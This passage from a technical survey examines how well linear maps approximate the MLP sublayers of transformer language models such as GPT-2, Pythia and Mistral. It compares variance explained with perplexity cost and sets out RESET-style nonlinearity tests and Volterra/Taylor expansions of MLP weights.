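
Balogh measured only the substitution cost, the rise in the whole model's perplexity when a surrogate replaces the sublayer. The surrogates were the ridge fits on 10,000 tokens described earlier. The six models had between 162 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and Balogh tested only five or six layers in the three smaller Pythia models.

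| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest replacement | Most expensive replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (345M) | 23 of 24 | layer 8, +1.6% | layer 23, +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | 36 of 36 | layer 5, +0.38% | layer 31, +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | layer 5, +8.6% | layer 2, +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | layer 12, +3.1% | layer 6, +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | layer 6, +7.4% | layer 2, +31.7% |
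| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | layer 10, +1.9% | layer 0, +513.2% |

Replacing any single MLP in GPT-2 Large with one matrix raises perplexity by at most 3.7 percent. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing the MLP in any one of layers 7 to 15 raises perplexity by less than 4 percent, but replacing the first MLP raises it from 17.7 to roughly 109. Balogh writes that every model has middle layers where the increase is under 4 percent, but the table contradicts this for Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B. Balogh also reports layers where the modified model outperforms the original, but in those results a gate still sends some tokens through the MLP.

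The degradation from replacing Pythia's first MLP with a linear surrogate rises from 27 percent at 1 billion parameters to 513 percent at 2.8 billion, which Balogh interprets as a sharp threshold of scale. The sample size may explain part of the jump. Because Pythia's attention and MLP run in parallel, the first MLP's only input is the normalized embedding of the current token. Its output depends only on that token, so repeated tokens add no new information to the fit. Ten thousand tokens of English text typically include two or three thousand distinct ones, while each output of the surrogate for Pythia-2.8B has 2,561 coefficients. The fit can therefore come close to memorizing the tokens in the sample while remaining poorly determined for all others. The smaller Pythia models have fewer coefficients to estimate. In GPT-2, attention adds context to the first MLP's input, and replacing that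 MLP in GPT-2 Large caused a degradation of only 1.8 percent. This explanation is an inference from the architecture, and a refit on a few hundred thousand tokens would test it.

Both surveys include Pythia-160m. At layer 2, Balogh's 118 percent is about 53 points above a baseline of 45.1, close to Whipp's 56 points. At layer 0, Balogh's 16.9 percent is less than 8 points, while Whipp reports 52. Their baselines and text windows differ, but that doesn't explain why the results agree at layer 2 and not at layer 0. The sample of distinct tokens matters most at layer 0, so it may also explain this disagreement.

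### Why variance explained and perplexity disagree

Which of Whipp's GELU models is more linear depends on which of the two measures is used. Pythia-160m has an average linear recoverability of 0.79 and GPT-2 only 0.57, yet replacing GPT-2's MLPs raises perplexity far less at the layers Whipp lists. The increases below are in points of perplexity, from baselines of 64.25 for GPT-2, 41.17 for llama-160m and 19.8 for TinyLlama, a gated model with 1.1 billion parameters.

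| MLP | Linear recoverability | Substitution cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 0 | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 0.67 | 5.5 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 0 | 0.92 | 52 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 1 | 0.45 | 63 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 10 | 0.86 | 12 |
| llama-160m, layer 0 | 0.96 | 76 |
| llama-160m, layer 3 | 0.98 | 40 |
| llama-160m, layer 10 | 0.56 | 8.8 |
| TinyLlama, two MLPs | 0.04 to 0.07 | 2.9 to 5.1 |

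The mismatch also appears outside Wikipedia text. On *Moby-Dick*, the affine map for llama-160m's layer 3 again explained 98 percent of the variance, but substituting the map made the model 57 points worse.

The damage from replacing an MLP with a linear surrogate depends partly on the size of the MLP's output. The surrogate's error has variance $(1-R^2)\operatorname{Var}(y)$, so a poor fit does little damage if the output is small. For example, if an MLP's output has 1 percent of the residual stream's variance and a linear recoverability of 0.2, its surrogate adds an error of 0.8 percent of the stream's variance. If another MLP's output has half the stream's variance, a surrogate that explains 96 percent of it still adds an error of 2 percent. Replacing the second MLP therefore disturbs the stream more, even though it is much more linear.

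The direction of the error also matters, as the earlier gradient argument implies. Salfati projected GPT-2's residual stream in blocks 3 to 8 onto its 256 most variable directions. This kept about 99.9 percent of the variance, but perplexity rose from 47 to 145. Similarly, in Whipp's survey, adding a few products of inputs to the surrogate for llama-160m's layer 0 raised the variance explained by only 0.002 but reduced the loss in performance from 76 points to 43.

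*On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) compares linear maps with small MLPs as surrogates for the updates that layers make to the stream. The average relative errors were almost equal, at 0.41 for the linear maps and 0.43 for the small MLPs, but the linear maps changed the model's next-token probabilities about twice as much, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. The linear maps' error correlated with this change at 0.80 where they fitted well, but at only 0.06 where they fitted badly, so a poor variance score is a weak predictor of how much a replacement will change the model's predictions.

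Linear recoverability describes the function that an MLP computes on its usual inputs, while substitution cost measures how much the rest of the model depends on the nonlinear remainder to predict a particular text. A low substitution cost can mean either that the MLP is close to linear or that the model barely depends on that MLP. To separate the two cases, a researcher can also delete the MLP or replace it with its average output, which explains none of the variance. Salfati did both with the last MLP of Mistral 7B. Deleting it raised perplexity by 3.05 points, and substituting the average output raised it by 4.51.

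TinyLlama shows why this control matters. A surrogate that explains 4 to 7 percent of the variance is little better than a constant, so most of the performance drop it causes probably comes from losing the MLP's varying output. The scores are also doubtful. The median score for single output coordinates was −0.02 in one MLP and −0.21 in the other. The best affine map cannot score below zero on the distribution for which it is best, so the negative scores point to estimation error or to a difference between the fitting text and the held-out text. At TinyLlama's width of 2,048, estimation error would lower the score of a fit on 12,000 tokens by about 0.2 if the output the map doesn't explain behaved like independent noise. Whipp treats the TinyLlama result as only a rough indication.

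The effect of substituting a surrogate is harder to interpret if the surrogate is then trained further. Whipp inserted the affine map for GPT-2's layer 1 and trained it for 200 steps on Wikipedia text, leaving the rest of the model fixed. Perplexity fell to 6.9 points below that of the unmodified model. But the same training applied to the original MLP lowered perplexity by 20.7 points, so the apparent improvement came from adapting to Wikipedia, and the affine map benefited much less from this than the original MLP did.

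### The effect of the skip connection

Earlier claims that transformers are nearly linear concerned whole layers with the skip connection included. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, compared the residual stream before and after each layer in models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families. With $X$ and $Y$ for the centered vectors at two successive layers, each matrix divided by its overall norm, their score is

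$$1-\min_A\lVert XA-Y\rVert^2 .$$

"Your Transformer Is Secretly Linear" reports a linearity score of about 0.99 between the embeddings entering and leaving a transformer layer. The score is substantially lower when the incoming stream is subtracted, leaving only what the layer added. The paper attributes the high score with the stream included partly to the small size of each layer's output relative to the stream.

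A short derivation shows how strong this effect is. Let $x$ be the incoming stream and $u$ the output added to it. The best affine map from $x$ to $x+u$ is the best affine map for $u$ plus the identity, so both fits leave exactly the same error. Only the variance in the denominator changes:

$$1-R^2_{x+u}=\big(1-R^2_u\big)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{\operatorname{Var}(x+u)} .$$

If the added output has 2 percent of the new stream's variance and an affine map explains only half of that 2 percent, the score with the skip connection included is still 0.99.

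*MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) applied the same score to two models that process images and text, both built on Mistral-7B, and reported high linearity with and without the skip connection. However, its second formula subtracts the incoming stream without rescaling the remainder. Because the score takes the minimum over all matrices, the fitted matrix can absorb the subtracted identity, so as written the two formulas always give the same value. The text scores also come from only 1,563 tokens with 4,096 coordinates each, and a linear map with that many free coefficients per output can generally fit so few points exactly, whatever the model does.

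Razzhigaev and colleagues also tracked the scores through training, which is relevant to Whipp's claim that linearity is learned. Over pretraining, the score between successive layers declined on average in every model they examined. Larger layer outputs could partly explain the decline, because this score includes the skip connection. Their fine-tuning results avoid this problem by using the score without the skip connection. They fine-tuned seven models on four tasks each, and that score rose in all 28 cases, by between 0.004 and 0.38. Training can therefore change how linear a layer is without changing its architecture.

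### A score based on optimal transport

Bouniot, Redko and colleagues (2023), in *From Alexnet to Transformers*, propose a different measure, which they apply to the activation functions of image models. They take the affine map $T$ that would carry a Gaussian with the input's mean and covariance to one with the output's mean and covariance at the least transport cost. They then compute the Wasserstein distance $W_2$ between the distributions of $T(X)$ and the true output $Y$, which is the root mean squared distance under the best possible matching of points:

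$$\rho_{\text{aff}}=1-\frac{W_2(T(X),Y)}{\sqrt{2\operatorname{tr}(C_{yy})}} .$$

The score is 1 for an activation function that acts linearly on its inputs. For an increasing function of one variable, the score is $1-\sqrt{1-\sqrt{R^2}}$, where $R^2$ is the share of variance that the best line explains. For a ReLU with standard normal input, the best line explains 73 percent of the variance, so the score is 0.62.

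In general, the score compares two distributions and does not depend on which input produced which output. For example, if a function flips the sign of a standard normal variable whenever its absolute value is below 1.54, the output is again standard normal. The transport score is then 1, but the best line explains almost none of the variance. The score is therefore a poor substitute for linear recoverability when the system is a whole MLP. Across image models, Bouniot and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.14 between their score and $R^2$. The supplement to *From Alexnet to Transformers* gives correlations from −0.78 to 0.90 for individual networks.

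### Evidence from larger models

Pythia-2.8B is the largest model in either MLP survey. There is even less evidence on gated MLPs, which many later models use. Whipp covers the 12 in llama-160m and the two in TinyLlama. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) provides some indirect evidence that MLPs have a useful linear part. A transcoder approximates an MLP using only a few active hidden units per token, which makes it easier to interpret. Adding a linear path from input to output improved the approximation without lowering the interpretability scores. The experiments include Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, but they do not measure how much of the MLP's output the linear path explains alone.

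Work on models above 3 billion parameters has mostly fitted either attention or units larger than the MLP. Salfati fitted linear maps to whole layers of Mistral 7B, leaving out the skip connection. The fraction of variance explained rose from 0.17 at layer 0 to 0.58 at layer 15 and 0.93 at layer 31, the last. Replacing the last layer with a linear map of rank 773 raised perplexity by 1.71 points, less than deleting that layer's MLP alone did.

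Salfati's scores are not comparable with Whipp's. They cover attention as well as the MLP, and Salfati divides by the total squared output without subtracting the mean, which raises the score when the average output is large. For GPT-2, Salfati reports about 0.95 at every depth, while Whipp's MLP scores range from 0.22 to 0.996. Salfati's table also lists GPT-2 values for blocks 15, 25 and 31, although the model has only 12 blocks. The Mistral fits used 8,192 tokens to estimate 4,096 coefficients per output. With so few tokens, a fit without a ridge penalty would have about twice the squared error of the true best linear map on new tokens, if the part that map can't explain behaved like noise. The rise with depth in Mistral may be real, but the exact values are uncertain.

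Erdogan and colleagues tested linear replacements of attention in models with up to 70 billion parameters, and of whole layers in models with 7 to 8 billion. Replacing four of Mistral-7B's 32 layers lowered its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 70.2 to 66.1, while a method that removed four layers reached 65.5. Linear replacement had a larger advantage in Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 67.2 against 64.3 for removal. Neither comparison separates the MLP's contribution from attention's.

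## Formal tests of linearity: RESET and its relatives

Variance explained measures how closely a linear map approximates a sublayer. Statisticians also have formal tests that give a yes-or-no result on whether a linear model is correct, at a chosen false-alarm rate. The best known is RESET, the regression specification error test. Neither Whipp nor Balogh uses such a test. It is unclear whether anyone has published a RESET test of a transformer sublayer, so the figures for sublayers below are derived from formulas, not measured on models.

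### How RESET works

Ramsey (1969), in *Tests for Specification Errors in Classical Linear Least-Squares Regression Analysis*, showed that several kinds of mistake in a linear model leave errors whose averages are not zero. If those averages vary with the inputs, some function of the inputs can predict the errors. RESET tries powers of the model's own fitted values. For one output $y$ and an input vector $x$, it has four steps:

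1. Fit $y=w\cdot x+b$ by least squares and record the fitted values $\hat y$ and the share of variance explained, $R_0^2$.
2. Add $\hat y^2$ and $\hat y^3$ as two extra inputs.
3. Refit the enlarged model and record its share of variance explained, $R_1^2$.
4. Compute the F statistic and compare it with the F distribution with $q$ and $n-p-q$ degrees of freedom.

With $n$ tokens, $p$ coefficients in the original model (including the constant) and $q$ added terms, the statistic is

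$$F=\frac{(R_1^2-R_0^2)/q}{(1-R_1^2)/(n-p-q)} .$$

The numerator is the improvement per added term, and the denominator is the improvement that a useless term would bring by chance. If the linear model is correct, $F$ is close to 1 on average. Both shares come from the tokens used for the fit, unlike linear recoverability, which uses held-out tokens.

R Documentation's *RESET Test* describes the usual function in the R statistics language, which adds the square and cube of $\hat y$ by default. It can also add powers of the individual inputs or of their first principal component. Higher powers of $\hat y$ cause numerical problems because they resemble one another. For a Gaussian $\hat y$ with mean zero, the square and the fourth power are correlated at 0.87. Estima, which makes econometrics software, warns of such problems above the third power and offers principal components of the powers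 as a remedy.

According to *Robust specification testing in regression* (DeBenedictis and Giles, 1998), the statistic follows the F distribution exactly if the inputs are fixed and the errors are independent and normal with equal variance. An MLP has no random errors, so if it were exactly linear on the data, both fits would be perfect and $F$ would be zero divided by zero. If it is not linear, the "errors" are the nonlinear remainder, which is a fixed function of the input. The F distribution is then at best an approximation, and it applies to the weaker hypothesis that the remainder is uncorrelated with $\hat y^2$ and $\hat y^3$.

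### Testing 768 outputs

RESET tests one scalar output at a time. An investigator can test a single output coordinate, or choose a direction $u$ in the output space and test the projection $u\cdot y$. The direction might be one along which the output varies strongly, or one to which later layers respond strongly. If the best linear approximation $Wx+b$ is already available, the fitted values are $u\cdot(Wx+b)$.

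The test then needs only two small regressions. The first regresses $\hat y^2$ and $\hat y^3$ on the 768 inputs and keeps the residuals. The second regresses the nonlinear remainder on those residuals. *Goodness of fit tests for high-dimensional linear models* (Shah and Bühlmann, 2015) shows that this gives the same F statistic as refitting the whole model. Since every output has the same inputs, all 768 tests can use one factorization of the input matrix.

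Testing each of 768 outputs at the 5 percent level would produce about 38 false alarms even if every output were linear. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, giving 0.000065 per test. For two added terms and a large sample, this raises the critical value of $F$ from 3.0 to about 9.6. The correction remains valid when the outputs are correlated, as they are in a sublayer.

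A multivariate version tests all outputs together. Giles and Keil (1996), in *Applying the RESET Test in Allocation Models*, studied models that divide a fixed total among several parts, such as a household's alcohol spending among beer, wine and spirits. Because the parts must sum to the total, they argue that every equation needs the powers of every equation's fitted values. An MLP's outputs have no such constraint, but the same design would let curvature along one output's fitted values explain another output's residual. With squares and cubes, it would add 1,536 terms to each of 768 equations, or about 1.2 million coefficients.

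Simulations give little support for testing 768 equations at once. Shukur and Edgerton, in *The small sample properties of the reset test as applied to systems*, compared seven multivariate versions of RESET. In systems of ten equations, only the version based on Rao's F statistic kept its false-alarm rate close to the chosen level. *Size and Power of the RESET Test as Applied to Systems* found that critical values from resampling correct the rate for all eight versions it examined. In both studies, however, the tests often missed real errors when the number of equations grew and the added powers were only weakly related to what the model lacked. Testing a handful of chosen projections is more practical, provided that the investigator chooses them on different tokens from those used in the test.

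### Statistical significance and effect size

Suppose an affine map with 769 coefficients explains 0.950 of an output's variance on 10,000 tokens, and adding $\hat y^2$ and $\hat y^3$ raises this to 0.951. Then

$$F=\frac{0.001/2}{0.049/9229}\approx 94 .$$

The 5 percent critical value is about 3, so the test overwhelmingly rejects linearity over a gain of a tenth of a percentage point. It also rejects at the Bonferroni threshold. At this sample size, a gain of about 0.00003 is enough to reject at the 5 percent level, and with 100,000 tokens, 0.000003 is enough.

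We also learn little from the test's result, because an MLP with a GELU activation is nonlinear by construction, and so is one with ReLU unless every neuron stays on one side of its bend. Outside that exception, the null hypothesis of linearity is known to be false before any data are collected. Rejecting it therefore adds nothing new, and failing to reject it means that the sample was too small or that the added terms were the wrong ones.

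The useful quantity is the size of the gain. As a share of the nonlinear remainder it is

$$\frac{R_1^2-R_0^2}{1-R_0^2}=\frac{0.001}{0.050}=2\ \text{percent}.$$

For a given sample size and number of terms, $F$ depends only on this share. If a linear fit explains 0.300 of another output's variance and the added terms raise this to 0.314, the share is again 2 percent and $F$ is again 94, even though the second output is far less linear and the added terms explain 14 times as much of its variance. An investigator should therefore report linear recoverability alongside the gain, both measured on held-out tokens.

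A formal test can also replace the hypothesis of exact linearity with one about the size of the departure, for example that the added terms explain at most 1 percent of the remainder. Under the usual assumptions about errors, this raises the critical value in the example from 3 to about 64. The observed statistic of 94 still exceeds it, so the test rejects this hypothesis too, which could not be concluded from the MLP's formula alone.

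### Nonlinearity that RESET misses

A small gain does not show that the remainder is complicated, because the fitted value is a single linear combination of the inputs and RESET detects curvature only along that combination. Take

$$y=x_1+x_2^2$$

with independent standard normal inputs. The square of $x_2$ is uncorrelated with both inputs, so the best linear approximation is $x_1+1$ and the remainder is $x_2^2-1$. The remainder holds two thirds of the output's variance. But in a large sample $\hat y$ depends only on $x_1$, so its powers are independent of the remainder. RESET rejects linearity about 5 percent of the time, which is its false-alarm rate, however many tokens the investigator adds.

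Adding the squares of the individual inputs would detect the nonlinearity in this example but would miss $x_1+x_2x_3$, whose nonlinear term is a product of two different inputs. The multivariate version would detect $x_2^2$ if the fitted value of some other output depended on $x_2$.

A sum of many neurons causes a milder form of the same problem. If an output adds $k$ ReLU neurons with independent standard normal pre-activations, about 88 percent of each neuron's remainder is quadratic. When all the output weights are equal, a Gaussian moment calculation shows that $\hat y^2$ captures $1/k$ of the quadratic part. When they have equal size but random signs, the curvatures largely cancel along the fitted direction and the captured share averages $1/k^2$.

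For 100 neurons, $\hat y^2$ thus explains about 0.9 percent of the whole remainder with equal weights and about 0.009 percent with random signs. With 10,000 tokens and 769 coefficients, a test that adds only the square would reject linearity almost always with equal weights but only about 15 percent of the time with random signs, even though the outputs are equally nonlinear. Trained MLPs have output weights of both signs, so the random-sign case is probably the better guide to them.

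Replacing the powers of $\hat y$ with other functions of $\hat y$ can help when the misspecification varies with $\hat y$. DeBenedictis and Giles used sines and cosines, which can follow a curve over its whole range. In one simulation with 50 observations, a missing variable and a 10 percent significance level, RESET detected the error in 59 percent of samples, and a sinusoidal version detected it in 99.9 percent. But the sines and cosines are still functions of $\hat y$ alone, so they would also fail on $x_1+x_2^2$.

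As that simulation suggests, RESET can reject a linear fit because of missing variables rather than nonlinearity. An MLP's recorded input completely determines its output, so no variables are missing. But Erdogan and colleagues fitted attention using only the vector at the current position, and RESET could reject such a fit because it leaves out earlier positions. Attention also has a sign symmetry that can hide its nonlinearity from tests that use only even powers.

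### Tests that search more widely

RESET belongs to a large family of tests. If a linear model is correct, its errors are uncorrelated with every function of the inputs. Lee, Xi and Zhang (2014) point out in *Testing for Neglected Nonlinearity Using Regularized Artificial Neural Networks* that different choices of function give different tests. Lee, White and Granger (1993) compare several of these tests in *Testing for neglected nonlinearity in time series models*. The counts below are for an MLP with 768 inputs.

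| Test | Added functions | Number of functions | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keenan | square of the fitted value | 1 | curvature in other directions, and cubic curves |
| RESET | square and cube of the fitted value | 2 | curvature in other directions |
| Tsay | all products of two inputs | 295,296 | purely cubic remainders, if inputs are Gaussian |
| Teräsvirta, Lin and Granger | all products of two or three inputs | about 76 million | structure of fourth and higher order |
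| White's neural network test | logistic neurons with random weights | the user's choice | directions that the random weights do not cover |

Tsay's test detects the square in $x_1+x_2^2$, but it needs at least 296,066 tokens, one more than the number of coefficients. The matrix of products between all the terms would take about 700 gigabytes in double precision. Reducing the inputs to their 50 most variable directions leaves only 1,275 products and makes the test easy to compute, but it could discard directions that matter. Salfati's projection of GPT-2's residual stream kept 99.9 percent of the variance and still tripled perplexity.

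The neural network test adds hidden neurons with random input weights and checks whether their outputs correlate with the linear model's errors. It is different from White's better-known test for unequal variance. Lee and colleagues used 10 or 20 neurons. The neurons' outputs tend to resemble each other and the original inputs, so the test keeps only two or three of their principal components. Teräsvirta, Lin and Granger replaced the random neurons with the polynomial terms that approximate them, which removes the randomness but produces the very large number of terms shown in the table.

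With enough random neurons, White's test can in principle detect any nonlinearity, but in 768 dimensions it needs a great many. The quadratic functions of 768 inputs form a space of 295,296 dimensions, so 1,000 random neurons capture at most about 0.3 percent of a quadratic remainder with no special structure. The size of the weights also matters. Lee, Xi and Zhang note that very small weights make the neurons almost linear, while very large ones saturate them.

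For an MLP, random neurons are also unnecessary, because the investigator has the real ones. Adding all 3,072 neurons of a GPT-2 small MLP to the regression reproduces the output exactly, so that test is trivial. Adding a subset is more informative, because the improvement in fit measures how much of the remainder those neurons account for. The choice of subset must not depend on the outputs used in the test. In simulations by Lee, Xi and Zhang, choosing test functions for their correlation with the output raised the false-alarm rate, severely for some selection methods, while using ordinary principal components did not.

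### Predicting the remainder

Shah and Bühlmann's residual-prediction tests don't require choosing the functions in advance. They fit a linear model and then train any prediction method, such as a random forest, to predict its errors. If the method predicts the errors better than it could predict noise, the linear model leaves out part of the relationship.

The calibration is simple when there are more observations than inputs. The investigator generates $B$ sets of random normal errors, fits the same linear model to each, scales the residuals to unit length and runs the same prediction method on them. If the method predicts $k$ of the simulated sets at least as well as it predicts the real residuals, the p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$. The F test is the special case in which the prediction method is least squares on a fixed list of added terms.

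A predictor that selects only a few terms can detect nonlinearity that an F test misses. Shah and Bühlmann tested for effects of squares and products of ten measurements taken from each of 442 diabetes patients. The F test on all the terms gave a p-value of roughly 10 percent, while a test using a family of Lasso regressions, which favor solutions with few non-zero coefficients, gave one below 1 percent.

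This version is feasible for an MLP in GPT-2 small, since 10,000 tokens exceed the 768 inputs, but its p-values require a lot of compute. With 249 simulated sets, the number in several of Shah and Bühlmann's experiments, no p-value can fall below 0.004. A Bonferroni correction for 768 outputs would need at least 15,359 sets, each with its own training run. The simulated errors are also independent of the input, unlike a sublayer's remainder.

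Splitting the data takes less compute. *Goodness-of-fit testing in high-dimensional generalized linear models* (2019) trains the predictor on a separate dataset and checks whether its predictions correlate with the errors in the main one. For a sublayer, the squared correlation on fresh tokens is an effect size, since it equals the share of the remainder's variance that a rescaled version of the prediction explains. One predictor with many outputs can cover all 768 coordinates in a single training run.

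Tests also exist for cases with more inputs than observations, although *A Two-Step Projection-Based Goodness-of-Fit Test for Ultra-High Dimensional Sparse Regressions* (2024) describes such model checking as not yet systematically studied. A linear map can generally fit any outputs exactly in these cases, so Shah and Bühlmann test whether a *sparse* linear model, with few non-zero coefficients, is adequate. Nothing suggests that a sublayer's best linear approximation should be sparse, and it is easy to record enough tokens that observations outnumber inputs.

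### Designed inputs

Engineers can often measure nonlinearity without a regression test, by driving a device at odd multiples of a base frequency and looking for even distortion at the even multiples, as described earlier. Schoukens, Marconato and colleagues (2014), in *System Identification in a Real World*, also leave some odd multiples out of the input, so that a response there reveals odd nonlinearities such as cubing. Repeating the signal separates both kinds of distortion from measurement noise, because only the noise changes between repetitions.

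Schoukens and colleagues demonstrate the method on an electronic circuit that imitates a mass on a stiffening spring. The distortions were 30 decibels below the linear response, or about a thousandth of its power, when the input was weak, but as large as the linear response when the input was strong. They advise comparing the distortion with the accuracy the application needs, and do not ask whether it is statistically significant.

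An MLP has no frequencies of its own, but the investigator can evaluate it at any input, and a simpler design separates the same two kinds of distortion. Let $f$ be the MLP, $\mu$ the mean input and $d$ the deviation of a recorded input from the mean. Evaluating the MLP at the mirror-image input $\mu-d$ gives

$$f_{\text{even}}(d)=\tfrac12\big[f(\mu+d)+f(\mu-d)\big]-f(\mu),\qquad f_{\text{odd}}(d)=\tfrac12\big[f(\mu+d)-f(\mu-d)\big].$$

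The even part is entirely nonlinear. The odd part contains the linear response, and the residual of a linear fit to it is odd distortion. Separating the two parts takes one extra evaluation per token, and a p-value is unnecessary without noise.

For a GELU neuron whose pre-activation is zero at the mean input, the result follows from the formula:

$$z\,\Phi(z)=\tfrac12 z+z\big(\Phi(z)-\tfrac12\big).$$

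The second term has the same value at $z$ and $-z$, so all of the neuron's nonlinearity is even. The same holds for ReLU and Swish. A neuron whose pre-activation is not zero at the mean generally has both even and odd distortion. The weakness of the design, as with all artificial inputs, is that text may never produce the mirror-image vectors.

### Dependent tokens and unequal variance

An MLP processes each position separately, but neighboring tokens in recorded text share a topic and a context, so their inputs are similar and 10,000 tokens carry less information than 10,000 independent draws. For RESET, the relevant correlation is between the products of the remainder and the added term at different tokens. If this correlation is 0.3 between neighbors and decays geometrically, the variance of the average product is $1.3/0.7\approx1.86$ times what it would be if the products were uncorrelated.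 The 10,000 tokens then carry about as much information as 5,400 independent draws, and correcting for this lowers the $F$ of 94 to about 51.

Econometricians often use the Newey-West correction, which estimates the effect of such correlations from the data. In simulations by DeBenedictis and Giles with only 50 independent observations, the correction raised RESET's false-alarm rate from 10 to 24 percent, but the distortion should be much smaller with thousands of tokens. Another option is to resample whole articles or long stretches of text, which keeps neighboring tokens together.

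For this reason, Whipp cross-validated on consecutive blocks of text. The standard deviation of linear recoverability between blocks reached 0.062 for one GPT-2 MLP. This is not directly comparable to a gain of 0.001, though it is far larger, because both models in a RESET test are scored on the same text and their scores tend to rise and fall together. A better check is to compute the gain within each block and measure how much it varies between blocks.

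Repeated tokens are an extreme case in the first MLP of a Pythia model, where they produce identical inputs because the input depends only on the current token. There the resampling should draw from the list of distinct tokens and include every occurrence of each token drawn.

Unequal variance can cause false alarms even when tokens are independent. One example is $y=x_1+x_1x_2x_3$ with independent standard normal inputs. The best linear approximation is $x_1$, and the remainder $x_1x_2x_3$ is uncorrelated with $x_1^2$, so the true coefficient on the added square is zero. But the remainder varies more when $x_1$ is far from zero, which is also where $x_1^2$ varies most, so the estimated coefficient has five times the variance given by the standard formula. In large samples, a nominal 5 percent test that adds only the square rejects about 38 percent of the time.

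Giles and Keil note that the F version of RESET is invalid under unequal variance, while a Wald version with a robust covariance estimate is valid in large samples. The R function accepts such an estimate. In the example, the robust version would bring the rejection rate back to about 5 percent, but it would then miss a remainder that accounts for half of the output's variance.

### Practical uses for sublayers

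The tests are still useful for measuring structure with little computation. An investigator could compute the RESET gain for all 768 output coordinates, or for a set of principal directions, and rank them. A large gain on held-out tokens means that applying a one-variable curve to the linear prediction noticeably improves it, so that output is a candidate for a very simple nonlinear surrogate. A small gain is inconclusive because the curvature may lie in other directions.

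Comparisons between layers need equal numbers of tokens, preferably the same ones, because $F$ grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. A layer tested on 30,000 tokens would have about three times the $F$ of an identical layer tested on 10,000. Models of different widths also require different numbers of coefficients, so the held-out share of the remainder is safer than $F$ for comparing them.

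Residual prediction can also check a surrogate that is already nonlinear. The investigator trains a flexible predictor on the surrogate's errors and tests it on held-out tokens. If the predictor explains 30 percent of the error variance, the surrogate has missed structure that another model can learn from the same inputs, and the inputs the predictor relies on may indicate what to add. If it explains none, the error still has structure, because the sublayer's input fully determines it, but that predictor could not learn the structure from the available tokens.

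## Volterra and polynomial expansions of an MLP

RESET adds powers of a single fitted value to a linear model, so it misses curvature in other directions. A polynomial in all the inputs can capture curvature in every direction, but it has far more coefficients. For systems with memory, engineers use a version of this polynomial called the Volterra series.

### The series and its size

For a system with one input signal $u(t)$ and one output $y(t)$, the series in discrete time is

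$$y(t)=h_0+\sum_{\tau}h_1(\tau)\,u(t-\tau)+\sum_{\tau_1,\tau_2}h_2(\tau_1,\tau_2)\,u(t-\tau_1)\,u(t-\tau_2)+\dots$$

The first sum is an ordinary linear filter. The second weights every product of two past inputs, the third every product of three, and so on. The arrays $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are the Volterra kernels. In *Low-rank tensor recovery for Jacobian-based Volterra identification of parallel Wiener-Hammerstein systems*, Usevich, Dreesen and Ishteva (2021) compare the series to a Taylor expansion whose variables are the past inputs. The output is linear in the coefficients, so least squares can estimate them, but their number grows very quickly with the degree.

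An MLP has no memory. The delays therefore drop out, and the coordinates of the current input vector take the place of the past inputs. *KVNN* (2026) uses the same form for other fixed-length inputs, such as image patches. The result is an ordinary polynomial in several variables:

$$y=H_0+\sum_jH_j\,x_j+\sum_{j,k}H_{jk}\,x_jx_k+\sum_{j,k,l}H_{jkl}\,x_jx_kx_l+\dots$$

Each coefficient is a vector with one entry per output. Since $x_ix_j$ equals $x_jx_i$, there are $\binom{d+k-1}{k}$ distinct products of degree $k$ in $d$ inputs.

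| Degree | Distinct products of 768 inputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 768 |
| 2 | 295,296 |
| 3 | 75,792,640 |
| 4 | about 14.6 billion |

The degree-two kernel alone has about 227 million coefficients across the 768 outputs of an MLP in GPT-2 small, 48 times the MLP's parameter count. Estimating each coefficient separately would produce a surrogate much larger than the original MLP.

### Reading the kernels from the weights

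The weights already contain the kernels in compact form. Let $\mu$ be the mean input, $\delta=x-\mu$ the deviation from it, $w_i$ the input weights of neuron $i$, and $v_i$ its column of $W_{\text{out}}$. The neuron's pre-activation is $m_i+w_i\cdot\delta$, where $m_i$ is its value at the mean input. Expanding the activation function about $m_i$ gives

$$\phi(m_i+w_i\cdot\delta)=\sum_k\frac{\phi^{(k)}(m_i)}{k!}\,(w_i\cdot\delta)^k .$$

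Multiplying out the power $(w_i\cdot\delta)^k$ produces every product of $k$ inputs, each with the matching product of input weights. Summing over neurons then gives the degree-$k$ kernel:

$$H_{j_1\dots j_k}=\sum_i\frac{\phi^{(k)}(m_i)}{k!}\;v_i\;w_{i,j_1}w_{i,j_2}\cdots w_{i,j_k}.$$

Each neuron contributes its output vector times the $k$-fold product of its input vector. A kernel of any degree needs only one number per neuron beyond the two weight matrices, or 3,072 numbers in GPT-2 small. To evaluate the degree-$k$ term, a program raises each $w_i\cdot\delta$ to the power $k$, multiplies it by the neuron's coefficient and applies $W_{\text{out}}$, without building the array of 227 million entries.

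Wray and Green (1994), in *Calculation of the Volterra kernels of non-linear dynamic systems*, derived this formula for networks with one hidden layer whose inputs are past values of a signal. To find the kernels of a biological system, they trained a network to imitate the system and computed the kernels from the network's weights. They tested the method on a linear filter followed by a squarer, whose only kernel is known exactly, and recovered that kernel more accurately than an established estimation method did. A transformer's MLP is already a trained network, so the imitation step is unnecessary.

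### Taylor and Wiener expansions

The formula above is a Taylor expansion, so it depends only on the activation function's derivatives at one point. It cannot capture the nonlinearity of a ReLU neuron. Away from the bend, every derivative after the first is zero, so the expansion is a straight line. At the bend, the derivatives do not exist.

A Taylor expansion can also fail for a smooth activation function, because the series may converge only near its center. The series for the hyperbolic tangent about zero converges only within $\pi/2$ of zero, and Wray and Green warn that their formula diverges for a neuron with a larger bias. They suggest expanding about the bias instead. The series for Swish about zero converges only within $\pi$ of zero.

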